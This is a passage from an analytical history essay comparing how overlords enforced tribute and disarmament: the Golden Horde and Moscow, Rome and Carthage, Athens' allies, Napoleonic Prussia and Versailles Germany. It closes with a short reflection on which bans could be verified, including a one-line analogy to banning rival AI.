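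The khan had no reliable way to find out which story was true, but he could hear from a second prince who had reason to contradict the first. Rivalry between the princes gave him much of the information that Ghazan tried to get from inspectors, and at less expense. The information was poor, though, because every informer wanted something. In 1282 Prince Andrei, a son of Alexander Nevsky, denounced his elder brother Dmitri and came home with Tatar troops, who stormed the town of Pereyaslavl. In 1293 he and several other princes complained again, and the khan's brother Duden led an army that seized Vladimir, Moscow, Dmitrov and other towns, which the chronicler called "unoffending". Novgorod sent Duden presents to keep his soldiers away.

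The princes competed for the yarlyk, the khan's patent of office. Each prince needed one for his own principality, and the most valuable was the patent for the grand principality of Vladimir, whose holder ranked above the other princes of the north-east. A prince who wanted it had to go to the khan's court, sometimes for months, and might not come back.

The khans left all of these princes armed. Princes and their retinues had to join Mongol campaigns, and even Daniil of Galicia in the south-west, who is sometimes described as only a formal vassal, owed both tribute and military service. Halperin finds no direct evidence that the Mongols conscripted ordinary soldiers in Rus', although Rus' regiments served the Mongol emperors of China. A ban on arms would also have undermined the collection of tribute, because once the tax farmers had gone, a prince needed soldiers to make his towns and his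 weaker neighbours pay. If a prince disobeyed, the Horde relied on other princes to oppose him and sent a punitive raid if they failed.

### Tver and Moscow

In 1300 Moscow was a minor principality. The *Chronology of the Early History of Moscow*, which summarises the work of the historian John Fennell, records that Moscow's princes acquired Kolomna, Serpukhov, Pereyaslavl and Mozhaisk between 1301 and 1304, and tripled their territory. Tver, to the north-west, was then stronger than Moscow, and its prince Mikhail held the patent for Vladimir.

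Yuri of Moscow married a sister of Khan Özbeg and obtained the patent in 1317. He marched on Tver with an army of Muscovites and Tatars, but its prince, Mikhail, defeated them. The khan's sister died in Mikhail's captivity, and in 1318 Özbeg had Mikhail executed at Sarai. In 1321 Yuri collected the 2,000 roubles that Tver owed in tribute. He took the silver to Novgorod instead of handing it to the khan's envoy, and in 1322 Özbeg gave the patent to Mikhail's son Dmitri. Dmitri killed Yuri at Sarai in 1325 and was executed there the next year, either for the murder or perhaps, as the chronology suggests, for leaning towards Lithuania. The patent went to his brother Aleksandr.

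All three men had held the patent, and all three died at the khan's court within eight years. So far the system worked as a suzerain might wish. Mikhail had beaten Tatar troops and still went to Sarai to answer for it, and Yuri lost his office within about a year of diverting the tribute. The khan could find out about missing silver when a rival dynasty had paid it and wanted to bring down the prince who collected it.

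In 1327 the people of Tver killed Chol-khan, a relative of Özbeg who had come to the city with a large escort. In the chronicle tale about the rising, Chol-khan meant to rule Tver himself and convert its people to Islam. Halperin dismisses this as propaganda, probably by monks. He points out that it would be the only time in nearly 250 years that a Mongol tried to take a Rus' throne. Yuri's brother, Ivan Danilovich of Moscow, joined the army that sacked Tver that winter. Novgorod gave the khan's envoys 2,000 roubles and sent gifts to the commanders. The historian P. N. Pavlov regarded the 2,000 as Novgorod's ordinary tribute, since the army had not attacked Novgorod.

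Özbeg seems at first to have divided the grand principality between Ivan and a prince of Suzdal, but in 1331 he gave all of it to Ivan. The khans then left it with Ivan and his sons for nearly thirty years. Tver had been Moscow's strongest rival, with an interest in watching it, but Tver was in ruins and could no longer serve the khans in this way.

### How much silver?

Apart from scattered sums such as Tver's 2,000 roubles, figures for the tribute survive only from the late fourteenth century onwards. They are in roubles, a unit of account that nobody minted as a coin, and people usually paid in silver bars.

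The best figures for the tribute come from the wills and treaties in which princes divided it among themselves. Historians usually put the total for the grand principality of Vladimir at 5,000 roubles under Dmitri Ivanovich of Moscow, Ivan's grandson. From about 1401 the documents give 7,000. Historians disagree about whether these were real totals. In the treaty of about 1401, the prince of Serpukhov owes 105 roubles from the district of Uglich "into seven thousand". Pavlov read 105 as the whole payment. V. A. Kuchkin argues that princes calculated their shares per notional thousand roubles, so Uglich owed 105 for each of the seven thousands, or 735 in all. The treaty's wording seems to fit Pavlov's reading better, but a notional thousand certainly appears in later documents.

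Estimates for the whole of north-eastern Rus' differ far more.

| Roubles a year | Territory | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Tver, 1321 | Chronicle |
| 5,000 | Grand principality of Vladimir, late 14th century | Princes' wills and treaties |
| 7,000 | The same with additions, from about 1401 | Princes' wills and treaties |
| 8,500 | Vladimir with Nizhny Novgorod, about 1399 | Seleznev, from the number of households |
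| 13,000–14,000 | North-eastern Rus' | Pavlov, very tentatively |
| 85,000 | Grand principality of Vladimir, 1384 | G. V. Vernadsky, from the tax rate |
| 145,000 | Eastern Rus' without Novgorod | Vernadsky, assuming the same rate elsewhere |

The figures of 8,500 and 85,000 roubles come from the same evidence. A chronicle lists 17 t'my for Vladimir, or 170,000 taxpaying households, and in 1384 collectors took half a rouble from each village, which Vernadsky and Seleznev both treat as one sokha. Half a rouble from 170,000 households comes to 85,000 roubles. Vernadsky assumed that all of it went to the khan. Seleznev thinks the khan received a tenth, in line with the original demand for a tithe, and the princes kept the rest.

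Seleznev's total of 8,500 roubles matches the documents if the 7,000 roubles in the treaty are added to a separate 1,500 for Nizhny Novgorod. But Pavlov believed that the 7,000 already included Nizhny Novgorod, and if he was right, the total does not match. Also, the Mongols had demanded a tenth of what people owned, which is much more than a tenth of what a prince collected in tax.

Vernadsky's figures still look too high. Rus' had no silver mines and imported its silver through trade. Seleznev cites an estimate that Novgorod earned about 2,800 roubles a year from squirrel skins at the peak of exports in the late fourteenth century. A yearly tribute of 145,000 roubles would have been about fifty times that. A tribute of around 10,000 roubles is more plausible, although no document proves it.

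The Horde also took an interest in the gap between what princes levied and what they sent. In the winter of 1408 Edigu, an emir who ruled through khans he chose himself, marched on Moscow and sent Grand Prince Vasili I, Dmitri's son, a list of offences. Edigu wrote that Vasili had been taking a rouble from every two sokhas throughout his realm, and asked where the silver was going.

The rate in Edigu's letter is the same half-rouble per sokha as in 1384. If the khan had a right to all of it and Seleznev's figures are correct, about nine-tenths of the tribute was missing, far more leakage than in the worked example of the bargaining model. If the khan was entitled to only a tenth, Vasili may have owed nothing more and was simply collecting a large tax of his own, which he could blame on the Tatars. Edigu was making a case for war, so he had good reason to claim all of it. His letter is good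 evidence that the Horde's ruler knew the rate of the tax and suspected his collector, but not of how much Vasili kept. Edigu also had no convenient remedy. He besieged Moscow, failed to take it and went home with a ransom of 3,000 roubles.

### How the collector grew strong

Ivan Danilovich's nickname was Kalita, or "Moneybag". Halperin thinks his takeover of tribute collection helped Moscow expand, and the documents suggest several ways it did so.

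Purchase was one way Moscow's princes gained territory. In his will of 1389, Dmitri described Galich, Beloozero and Uglich, three substantial territories, as lands his grandfather Ivan had bought. No account book connects the purchases to the tribute, but Ivan handled the silver of the whole north-east and nobody could easily check his deliveries, so he was well placed to buy out his poorer neighbours.

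Ivan could also make demands in the khan's name and keep what he gained. In 1333 he returned from the Horde and demanded from Novgorod the "silver from beyond the Kama", the wealth of the fur country to the north-east. According to a chronicle from that region, he accused Novgorod and the town of Ustyug of failing to pay the khan's tribute for the Vychegda and Pechora lands. The debt may have been invented, but they gave him the right to tax both lands, and Moscow's princes took tribute from the local people from then on.

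Collecting the tribute also gave the grand prince power over lesser princes, because they paid their share through him. The prince of Serpukhov paid 320 of the 5,000 roubles. Princes who kept the right to deal directly with the khan saw it as a mark of independence, and the princes of Suzdal had it written into a treaty as late as 1445. Yaroslavl's tribute was counted separately for decades after parts of the principality had passed to Moscow's ruling family, but by 1486 it was included in the general total.

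Taxpayers in the weaker principalities bore much of the cost. Kirill, a nobleman of Rostov and the father of St Sergius of Radonezh, lost his fortune to heavy tribute and frequent visits from Tatar envoys, whom the local people had to feed and house. He moved his family to Radonezh, in Moscow's territory.

Moscow had other advantages. It controlled useful rivers, and in 1311 Metropolitan Peter, the head of the Rus' church, stopped an army from Tver from marching on Nizhny Novgorod. Peter was buried in Moscow in 1326, which gave the city a religious importance that Tver lacked. Moscow also began expanding before any of its princes held the patent, so tribute collection cannot explain its first gains. But from the 1330s the khans' tribute financed Moscow's rise as a rival to them, and the khans supported its princes with their armies.

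The historian Arsenio Martinez calls Ivan's right to farm the taxes the "beginning of reunification of Russia". Halperin objects that there had been no unified Russia to reunite and that later Muscovite writers described what had been ordinary expansion as unification. This matters for judging the khans, who in the 1330s were backing an obedient prince in a divided country and had no reason to see him as a future national ruler.

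### From Kulikovo to the Ugra

In 1359 the Horde fell into a civil war in which khans overthrew one another, often within months. In 1360 one of them gave Vladimir to the princely house of Suzdal and Nizhny Novgorod. Kuchkin relates in *The Muscovite Grand Prince Yuri Dmitrievich* that early in 1363 Moscow's troops drove the new grand prince out and declared Vladimir the property of their own prince, the young Dmitri. In 1371 Mikhail Aleksandrovich of Tver arrived at Vladimir with a patent from Mamai, the commander who controlled the western half of the Horde, but could not get into the city. Four years later, Moscow and its allies defeated Tver. By then the khan's patent was effective only if soldiers enforced it, and Moscow had more soldiers in Rus' than anyone else.

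On 8 September 1380 Dmitri defeated Mamai himself at Kulikovo Field, near the upper Don, and so earned the name Donskoi. *The Library of the Literature of Old Rus'* (1999), a collection edited by Dmitri Likhachev and others, calls the victory the main event in the history of Rus' from the mid-fourteenth to the mid-fifteenth century. Halperin is more reserved, noting that even the epic about the battle dwells on Muscovite losses and that no text in any East Slavic language mentions a "Tatar yoke" before the seventeenth century. Dmitri had fought a usurping commander who was not a descendant of Genghis Khan, and it is not clear that he meant to end his obligations to a legitimate khan.

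Tokhtamysh, who was of Genghis's line, defeated Mamai, reunited the Horde and in 1382 marched on Dmitri's capital, Moscow. Two princes of Nizhny Novgorod, Dmitri's brothers-in-law, were with the Tatar army and swore to the defenders that Tokhtamysh would do them no harm. The defenders opened the gates and the Tatars sacked the city. The next year Dmitri sent his son Vasili to the Horde, where Mikhail of Tver was also seeking the patent. A chronicler wrote that Tokhtamysh accepted Vasili "at 8,000 silver". A. A. Gorsky takes this to be two years of tribute for Vladimir, while Seleznev thinks it may have been the promised yearly payment. Either way, Moscow bought the patent back, and the heavy levy of 1384 followed.

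Tokhtamysh had shown that a united Horde could still beat Dmitri, the victor of Kulikovo, but he left him in possession of Vladimir. In his will of 1389, Dmitri passed Vladimir to Vasili as a family inheritance. The will also provided for the possibility that God would "change the Horde" and his sons would no longer have to pay it tribute. In that case, Dmitri expected the taxpayers to go on paying, and each son was to keep the tribute from his own lands.

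The Horde's recovery was short. Tokhtamysh quarrelled with Timur (Tamerlane), the conqueror of Central Asia who had helped him to power, and in 1395 Timur routed his army and wrecked Sarai. Edigu's march on Moscow in 1408 was the last great punitive raid by a ruler of the whole Horde. By the middle of the fifteenth century the Horde had split into several khanates, including Crimea, Kazan and the Great Horde. The Great Horde stayed on the steppe and claimed the old overlordship of Rus'.

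Moscow was also weak, because a long war within its ruling family had undermined Grand Prince Vasili II. According to *The Tverian Land*, his weakness gave Boris of Tver unexpected influence over the north-east. The princes did not stand together against the khans. In a treaty of the late 1430s, which Gorsky quotes in *Dating Prince Yuri Dmitrievich's Campaign into the "Tatar Land"*, Boris stipulated that Tver would contribute nothing if the khan penalised Moscow for fighting him.

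Ivan III, Vasili's son, absorbed most of the remaining principalities and stopped paying the Great Horde sometime in the 1470s. In the autumn of 1480 its khan, Ahmed, came to enforce payment. The two armies faced each other for weeks across the Ugra, a river south-west of Moscow. Ahmed tried to cross and failed, and he waited for his ally Casimir, king of Poland and grand duke of Lithuania, who never came. Ahmed went home in November, and rival Tatars killed him a few months later.

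### Moscow's growth or the Horde's division?

The Likhachev collection follows an older, more patriotic tradition in which Moscow gathered the Rus' lands, led them at Kulikovo and eventually freed them. *The Rus′ Principalities* attributes the weakening of Mongol rule by the first quarter of the fifteenth century to plague, the Horde's civil wars, Timur's attacks and the Horde's division into separate khanates. Halperin falls between the two. He argues that tribute collection contributed to Moscow's expansion, but he distrusts the Muscovite sources that present it as a campaign of liberation.

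The order of events suggests that the Horde's division was the main cause. Moscow seized Vladimir against a khan's wishes only after the Horde's civil war had begun. After Tokhtamysh reunited the Horde, he sacked Moscow within two years of its victory at Kulikovo, and the tribute resumed. The mid-fifteenth century is an even better test, because Moscow was fighting its own civil war and a strong khan should have been able to restore the old arrangement. Tatar armies still raided, and in 1445 one captured Vasili II and released him for an enormous ransom, but no khan could restore control over all of Rus'.

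The Horde's division weakened the khans, but Moscow's growth decided who would replace them and made it much harder for any of them to recover later. Without a single state strong enough to hold the Ugra, a weak Horde facing a dozen equal principalities could have gone on collecting from many of them, or Lithuania might have taken its place. The khans had contributed to Moscow's growth by leaving collection with one family after 1331. This was convenient and fairly safe while the Horde was united, because a grand prince who withheld tribute could expect the khan to send an army. The civil war removed that threat, while the family still controlled the tribute money.

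Martinez attributes the delay to the princes' need for the Horde's help against Poland and Lithuania, which he argues kept them loyal during its troubles. Halperin answers that Moscow was fighting only Lithuania in this period, and that the princes could not try to throw off a yoke when they did not yet have that concept. The second reply goes slightly too far, since a prince can want to stop paying without having a word for his oppression, as Dmitri's will shows. But Halperin is right that the princes did not treat independence as a common cause. Most wanted either a better position under the khan or to keep the silver for themselves.

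The payments did not stop completely in 1480. Moscow paid tribute to the Great Horde again in 1502, the year the Crimean Tatars destroyed it, and Ivan III's will of 1504 still divided payments for Tatar expenses among his sons. The eldest was to contribute 717 roubles of every thousand, compared with 342 for the eldest in Dmitri's will, which suggests how far wealth had become concentrated in one line of the family. By then Ivan was choosing and installing the khans of Kazan.

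## Forbidding a defeated state to rearm

The khans of the Golden Horde let the princes of Moscow keep an army, and in 1480 Moscow's army stopped a khan at the Ugra River. Rome was more careful with Carthage. In 202 BC a Roman army under Publius Cornelius Scipio defeated Hannibal at Zama, in what is now Tunisia, and decided a war that had begun sixteen years earlier. Scipio let Carthage keep its own government but took away its fleet, its war elephants and its right to decide when to go to war.

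A ban on rearming requires a list of forbidden weapons, someone to detect possible breaches, someone to judge them, and a victor ready to act. The surviving versions of the treaty with Carthage are precise about the weapons but don't specify who would judge a dispute, an omission that harmed Carthage more over the next fifty years than the loss of its ships did.

### The terms of 201 BC

Polybius, a Greek hostage in Rome who became a friend of Scipio's family, wrote his *Histories* within a few generations of the treaty. Appian wrote *Punic Wars* about three and a half centuries after it. Both present the terms as Scipio's answer to the Carthaginian envoys, but they disagree on several points.

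| Subject | Polybius | Appian |
|---|---|---|
| Warships | Hand over all but ten triremes | Hand over all but ten |
| Elephants | Hand over all | Hand over all |
| War | None outside Africa, and none in Africa without Rome's consent | None against Masinissa or any other friend of Rome |
| Mercenaries | No rule | No recruiting among Celts or Ligurians |
| Payment | 10,000 talents over fifty years, at 200 a year | 250 talents a year for fifty years, and 1,000 more for Scipio's army |
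| Hostages | 100, aged 14 to 30 | 150 children, until Rome ratified the treaty |
| Territory | The African towns Carthage held before the war, except what had belonged to Masinissa or his ancestors | The land inside the "Phoenician trenches" |
| Home rule | Own laws and no Roman garrison | Roman troops to leave Africa within 150 days |

Polybius is probably right about the money. Appian's instalments add up to 12,500 talents, yet a few chapters later Appian has a Roman senator put the total at 10,000. (A talent was about 26 kilograms of silver, so at Polybius's rate Carthage owed roughly five tonnes a year.)

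The difference over war is more serious. In Polybius's version Carthage had to ask Rome before fighting anyone in Africa, while in Appian's it could still fight a tribe with no ties to Rome. But in both versions Carthage could not fight Masinissa on its own authority. He was the king of neighbouring Numidia, and his cavalry had helped win the battle at Zama.

The forbidden weapons were large and hard to hide. Hannibal had put about eighty elephants in his front line at Zama, and *The Interview Between Hannibal And Scipio In Africa*, a later retelling, adds that Carthage could not train any more elephants for war. Neither ancient list of the peace terms limits how many soldiers Carthage could keep, or the armour and catapults in its arsenals.

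Scipio's officers at first wanted to destroy Carthage. According to *Livy on the Battle of Zama (202bc)*, they changed their minds when they realized how long it would take to besiege such a strong city. Scipio also worried that his successor would arrive in time to claim the victory.

In a Senate debate that Appian reports, one speaker argues against the alternatives to the treaty. Giving Carthage to Masinissa would make him too strong, and it was better for Rome if the two quarrelled. If Rome kept the land and charged rent, guarding it would cost more than the rent brought in, and colonists would be exposed to Numidian raids. Ancient historians often composed such speeches themselves, so this may not be what anyone said in 201 BC. Butcher and Griffiths make the same point about rent with their inequality.

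Hannibal thought the terms generous. In Polybius's account, when a Carthaginian senator got up to speak against them, Hannibal pulled him down from the platform. He then apologised for his manners, explaining that he had been away from the city since boyhood, and told the assembly to thank the gods for an offer nobody would have expected a few days earlier.

### Rome as judge

Masinissa soon seized a good deal of Carthaginian territory, claiming that it had once been his. Carthage appealed to Rome. The Senate sent arbitrators and, according to Appian, told them to favour Masinissa as much as they could. He kept the land.

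Several decades of peace followed, and Carthage recovered faster than Rome can have expected. Appian credits its fertile soil and trade. The ban may have helped too, since the city no longer had a war fleet to pay for. In 191 BC Carthage offered to pay off the rest of its fifty-year debt at once, and the Senate refused. Rome evidently valued the instalments for more than the silver, most likely as yearly proof of obedience.

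Carthage's quarrel with Masinissa became violent again in the 150s. Carthalo, the commander of Carthage's auxiliary troops, attacked Numidians camped on disputed land. Roman envoys arrived, refused to hear either side, and walked between the two parties with outstretched hands as a signal to keep the peace. Masinissa therefore kept everything he had taken so far. He next claimed an area called the "big fields" and a district with fifty towns. Rome promised to arbitrate, then delayed until Carthage's case was almost hopeless.

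The commission that finally came included Marcus Porcius Cato, an elderly and influential senator. It asked both sides to submit the whole dispute to its judgement. Masinissa agreed. The Carthaginians, who had learned to distrust Roman judges, answered that Scipio's treaty needed no correction and that they were complaining only about breaches of it. The commissioners refused to judge only part of the dispute and went home.

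Appian can't have read the Senate's private instructions, and he knew how the story ended, so the secret orders may be a later guess based on the outcome. The outcome is less doubtful, because in his account no Roman mission ever made Masinissa give anything back. The treaty, as Polybius reports it, made this easy because it promised Masinissa whatever his ancestors had owned but named no places. Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century historian of Rome, thought the drafting looked almost designed to start disputes. He also pointed out that the treaty's wording barred Carthage from expelling Numidians even from land that was undisputedly Carthaginian, and that Rome judged the disputes while having its own interest in them.

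Khans also gave biased judgements in disputes between the princes of Rus'. But a khan who wronged a prince risked having to fight that prince's army, while Carthage had no comparable way to punish Rome for an unfair ruling.

### Timber and informers

Rome had no permanent inspectors in Carthage, so it relied on visiting envoys and on what Masinissa's family chose to report. The *Periochae*, ancient summaries of Livy's mostly lost history, record these reports in order. Envoys sent to settle a border dispute mentioned seeing a lot of timber in Carthage. Then a rumour reached Rome that a large Numidian army under a grandson or son of Masinissa's old rival Syphax was on Carthaginian soil, and Cato argued that its real target was Rome. A second mission rebuked the Carthaginian senate for collecting an army and ship timber "contrary to the treaty". Masinissa's son Gulussa came to Rome to say that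 Carthage was levying troops and building a navy, and the Senate sent ten investigators, who returned with Gulussa and said the same.

Neither Polybius nor Appian lists a ban on timber. Appian's terms forbid recruiting only among Celts and Ligurians, although the senator in Appian's debate speaks more broadly of a ban on enlisting soldiers. The Senate may have relied on a wider clause that neither list preserves, but the envoys seem more likely to have been stretching the treaty to cover anything that could be used for a fleet. Stored timber was hard to interpret, because Carthage depended on sea trade and needed the same wood for merchant ships as for warships. Gulussa's evidence was also doubtful, because his father gained land whenever Rome grew suspicious of Carthage.

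Archaeology gives some support to the suspicion that Carthage was rearming. Excavations in the 1970s dated the final form of its circular naval harbour, which had sheds for about 170 warships, to the second century BC. If the date is right, Carthage spent heavily on berths for a fleet it could not legally own. There is much less evidence of the fleet itself. When a Roman army crossed to Africa in 149 BC, nobody came out to fight it, and Appian says the Carthaginians despaired because they had no ships.

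### The war with Masinissa

By about 151 BC Cato wanted to invade at once. Publius Cornelius Scipio Nasica, another leading senator, replied that Rome still had no just cause. They agreed that Rome would stay at peace if Carthage burned its ships and dismissed its army, and that otherwise the next consuls would put war on the agenda. These terms are the best evidence that Carthage could still have saved itself by complying. Its senate had promised to obey an earlier Roman mission, but according to the *Periochae*, an official named Gesco roused the crowd against Rome and the envoys had to flee for their lives. Dismissing the army would also have left Carthage's fields open to Masinissa, who had already seized undefended land.

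The democratic party in Carthage then banished about forty of Masinissa's supporters. Masinissa sent two of his sons, including Gulussa, to demand that the exiles be allowed back. The Carthaginians shut the gates on them, and one of the democratic leaders ambushed Gulussa on his way home and killed some of his attendants. Masinissa responded by besieging the town of Oroscopa. Without asking Rome, Carthage sent 25,000 infantry under a general, Hasdrubal, to stop the siege. This was the plainest breach of the treaty in fifty years, although Appian notes that the treaty also forbade the siege.

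The armies fought all day without a clear result. Scipio Aemilianus, the adopted grandson of the victor of Zama, had come to collect elephants from Masinissa for Rome's war in Spain and watched from a hill. Carthage asked him to mediate and offered land and 1,000 talents, but the talks failed when it refused to hand over some Numidian deserters. Masinissa then surrounded Hasdrubal's camp. Roman envoys arrived with orders to stop the fighting if Masinissa was losing and to encourage him if he was winning. He was winning, and Appian writes that they encouraged him. The trapped army ate its horses, burned its shields for fuel and finally agreed to pay Masinissa 5,000 talents over fifty years. Gulussa's cavalry attacked the men as they left unarmed, and few of the 58,000 got home.

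### The surrender of 149 BC

Carthage tried to disown the breach. It condemned Hasdrubal and Carthalo to death and sent envoys to blame them for the war. A Roman senator asked why Carthage had not condemned them at the beginning rather than after their defeat, and the envoys had no answer. The envoys then asked how Carthage could atone, and the Senate told them to "make it right with the Roman people". When a second embassy asked what that meant, the Senate replied that the Carthaginians knew perfectly well.

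Utica, a port just up the coast from Carthage, expected war and surrendered to Rome, which gave the Romans a harbour to land in. The Senate declared war in 149 BC and, by Appian's account, secretly ordered the consuls not to stop until they had razed Carthage.

Carthage's last embassy found the Roman fleet already on its way and offered unconditional surrender. Polybius, in *The Third Punic War, 149-146 BCE*, explains that under Roman law a people who surrendered this way gave Rome their land, cities, inhabitants, rivers, temples and tombs, and remained "lords of nothing whatever". The Senate then agreed to let Carthage keep its freedom, laws and territory if it sent 300 sons of leading families as hostages within thirty days and obeyed whatever the consuls ordered next. The citizens noticed that the reply did not mention the city itself. A man named Mago told them they should have asked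 about it before surrendering.

The Carthaginians sent the hostages early. At Utica the consul Censorinus praised their promptness and asked why they needed weapons if they sincerely wanted peace. The envoys said they would disarm, but pointed out that Hasdrubal, the general they had condemned to please Rome, was camped outside their walls with 20,000 men. Censorinus said he would deal with Hasdrubal. Wagons then brought out armour for 200,000 men and 2,000 catapults. These numbers fit Appian's picture of a rich city, and show how little the treaty of 201 BC had limited weapons for land warfare.

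Once Censorinus had the weapons, he gave the last order. The Carthaginians were to leave their city, which Rome would destroy, and settle anywhere in their territory at least ten miles from the sea.

The Carthaginians refused. A mob killed some of the senators who had advised giving up the hostages and the arms. The government freed the slaves, begged Hasdrubal to forgive it for sentencing him to death, and turned the temples into workshops. Appian says the workshops made 100 shields, 300 swords, 500 darts and javelins, and 1,000 catapult missiles a day, and that women gave their hair for the catapult ropes. At that rate, replacing the shields alone would have taken five and a half years. But the consuls did not hurry to attack because they believed the city was defenceless, and men behind a wall fifteen metres high needed fewer shields than an army in the field.

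The siege lasted until 146 BC. When Scipio Aemilianus, by then in command, blocked the harbour, the Carthaginians dug a new way out to the sea and secretly built a fleet, according to a summary of Livy. The fleet lost its only battle. The inspectors who worried about timber had been right that Carthage could turn it into warships, though Carthage did so only after Rome had ordered the city's destruction. Scipio's troops took the city street by street over six days. The Romans sold the 50,000 survivors as slaves and made the territory a province, and nobody rebuilt the site for a century.

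### Why Rome destroyed Carthage

Officially, Rome was enforcing the treaty. According to the *Periochae*, it charged Carthage with having ships, sending an army beyond its borders, making war on a Roman ally and refusing to let Gulussa into the city. Carthage had certainly fought Rome's ally Masinissa. But by the summer of 149 BC it had condemned its generals, handed over hostages and then given up more weapons than the treaty mentioned. Rome did not stop there, which suggests that the Senate wanted more than obedience.

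Cato had seen how rich, populous and near Carthage was, and he said that Rome's liberty would never be safe while the city stood. His fear makes more sense as a fear of what Carthage might become in another fifty years, since it had just lost an army to Numidia without any Roman legions taking part. The demand that its people move ten miles inland fits this reading, because a city without a coast could never again have a navy, even if it broke its promises. Nasica was almost as wary of Carthage as Cato was, but in Appian he wants to spare it because fear of Carthage kept the Romans disciplined.

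Some modern historians think Rome's real fear was Masinissa. He had supporters inside Carthage and could easily have taken the city if it had no army, which would explain why the Senate wanted it emptied and not merely disarmed. Appian reports that Masinissa resented the consuls for taking over a war he had nearly won, and that they already suspected his loyalty. But a year earlier, Roman envoys had been urging him on. Rome may have wanted him to wreck Carthage but not to keep it, though no ancient source gives this as the Senate's reason.

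Greeks at the time argued about Rome's treatment of Carthage, and Polybius records their views without choosing between them. Some praised the Romans for removing a permanent threat. Others thought that Rome had once fought only until its enemies agreed to obey, but had since come to desire power as Athens and Sparta had. A third group objected that Rome had tricked Carthage by disarming it in stages while hiding what it meant to do. Rome's defenders answered that Carthage had surrendered unconditionally, so nothing Rome did afterwards could break a promise. This argument is legally sound, but it leaves out the Senate's public assurance that Carthage would remain free.

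Ambition probably made the war easier to start. Volunteers rushed to join an expedition that looked safe and profitable, though a couple of years before nobody had wanted to serve in Spain. But fear of Carthage's recovery explains most of what Rome did. Polybius, who was close to the men involved, writes that the Romans had settled on war and were looking for a respectable pretext, and that they nearly gave up the plan because they disagreed about how it would look abroad. The last instalment of the indemnity fell due at about the same time, in 151 BC, which ended Rome's most regular hold on the city. Cato was worried by Carthage's wealth, which the treaty had never forbidden, so Carthage could not have met his objection by obeying the treaty.

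Carthage was also unlucky in the order of events, because each concession it made to earn Rome's goodwill made it easier for Rome to break its word. The bargaining model deals with a vassal's promise that nobody can enforce, but in 149 BC nobody could enforce the promise made by Rome, the suzerain.

### Athens: allies who paid instead of rowing

A dominant state could also end up with unarmed allies without forbidding them to arm. After the Persian invasion of Greece, Athens led a league of Greek cities that continued the war at sea. When the league began in 478 BC, the Athenians decided which allies should send ships and which should pay, and set the payments at 460 talents in total. No list survives of the allies that first sent ships. Blackman, in *The Athenian Navy and Allied Naval Contributions in the Pentecontaetia*, is certain only of the islands of Lesbos, Chios and Samos and considers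 Thasos very probable, though he thinks the original number was quite large.

The navies of Athens' allies shrank because campaigning was tedious and took men away from home. Most allies arranged to give money instead, and Athens spent it on its own fleet, which it used to put down allies that revolted. In his *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides blames the allies themselves for lacking the equipment and experience to fight when they revolted.

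Athens did not need to search its tribute-paying allies for hidden triremes, because a trireme was of little use without about 170 oarsmen who had practised together, and these allies had stopped practising. Allies that kept fleets were far harder to subdue. Samos held out for nine months in 440–439 BC before Athens imposed a Roman-style ban, making it surrender its ships and pull down its walls. Tribute had disarmed the other allies earlier and with less resentment, at least at first.

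### Prussia: a cap on 42,000 men

Limits on soldiers are harder to enforce than limits on ships, as Napoleon found in Prussia. He crushed the Prussian army in 1806, and a convention of September 1808 limited it to 42,000 men for ten years. The convention also set separate limits for the infantry, cavalry, artillery and guards, and forbade a militia. French garrisons stayed in three fortresses on the Oder.

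Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who directed Prussia's military reforms, got around the cap with the Krümper system. Each company regularly sent a few trained men home and replaced them with the same number of recruits, whom it drilled briefly and then replaced in turn. The army stayed near the limit while the number of civilians with basic military training grew.

This evasion seems to have given Prussia a reserve of between 30,000 and 40,000 men by the beginning of 1813, not the secret army of 150,000 that patriotic writers later claimed. The reserve nearly doubled the trained force, but reservists made up only about one in eight of the roughly 270,000 men Prussia had under arms against Napoleon by late summer. Most of the others were new conscripts, volunteers and members of a militia that the king created in March 1813. Many of the militiamen began with pikes because there were not enough muskets,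 and Britain had to ship some in.

When Prussia went too far in 1811, calling up reservists and strengthening the Baltic fortress of Kolberg, Napoleon noticed and demanded that it stop. King Frederick William III gave way and removed General Blücher, the commander on that coast. The next year the king supplied about 20,000 men for Napoleon's invasion of Russia. The cap was still working fairly well when Napoleon lost most of his army there, and Prussia did its serious rearming openly in the few months after that.

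### Germany: inspectors without an army behind them

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in 1919, dealt with the Prussian trick. It limited the army to 100,000 volunteers and required ordinary soldiers to enlist for twelve years and new officers for twenty-five, so that few trained men would go back to civilian life. It also banned conscription, tanks, military aircraft, submarines and the general staff. The treaty provided for resident inspectors, which Rome never had in Carthage.

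The Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control worked in Germany from 1920 until January 1927. Its officers visited barracks and factories and supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and several million rifles. German liaison officers accompanied them and often knew their destinations in advance. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, the Germans stopped cooperating and most inspections lapsed. In a general inspection in the winter of 1924–25, inspectors still found many violations, including short-term recruits and an office that did the work of the forbidden general staff.

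The Allies punished this by staying in Cologne a year longer than planned. They then accepted German assurances, left the city in early 1926 and withdrew the inspectors a year later, although some violations had not been corrected. Britain in particular wanted better relations with Germany and was tired of the subject.

Germany hid its most ambitious work abroad. Its pilots trained at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from the mid-1920s, its tank crews trained near Kazan from 1929, and a German-backed firm in the Netherlands designed submarines. These programs were small, but they preserved skills that would have taken years to rebuild. When Hitler came to power in 1933, Germany still had nothing like the army or air force of a great power.

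The breach that mattered was Hitler's public announcement in March 1935 of conscription and an army of 36 divisions. Britain, France and Italy protested together, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy of up to 35 per cent of the British navy's tonnage.

### What made a ban enforceable

The bans worked best on things that a visitor could count. A war fleet was hard to hide because it needed sheds, crews and open water, and the fortresses that the Qing forbade Korea to build in 1637 would have been visible to any envoy. Trained men were much harder to detect, since a Prussian reservist working on a farm looked like any other farmhand. A ban on rival AI might face a similar problem with software. Requiring soldiers to enlist for long terms made hidden reserves less of a problem, because the number of men in barracks was then a fair guide to the number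 who could fight. Even repeated inspections could not establish whether timber and civilian factories were intended for military use.

A suzerain could tolerate some hidden preparation if rearming took a long time. Carthage launched another fleet only about two years into the siege, and the fleet still lost. Germany needed several years after 1933 to become as dangerous as its neighbours feared, and during that time any of them could have acted with smaller losses than they later suffered. Prussia rearmed faster because it mostly needed men and had already trained its officers and a core of soldiers. Outsiders could also shorten the time by supplying the missing weapons, as Britain did for Prussia in 1813.

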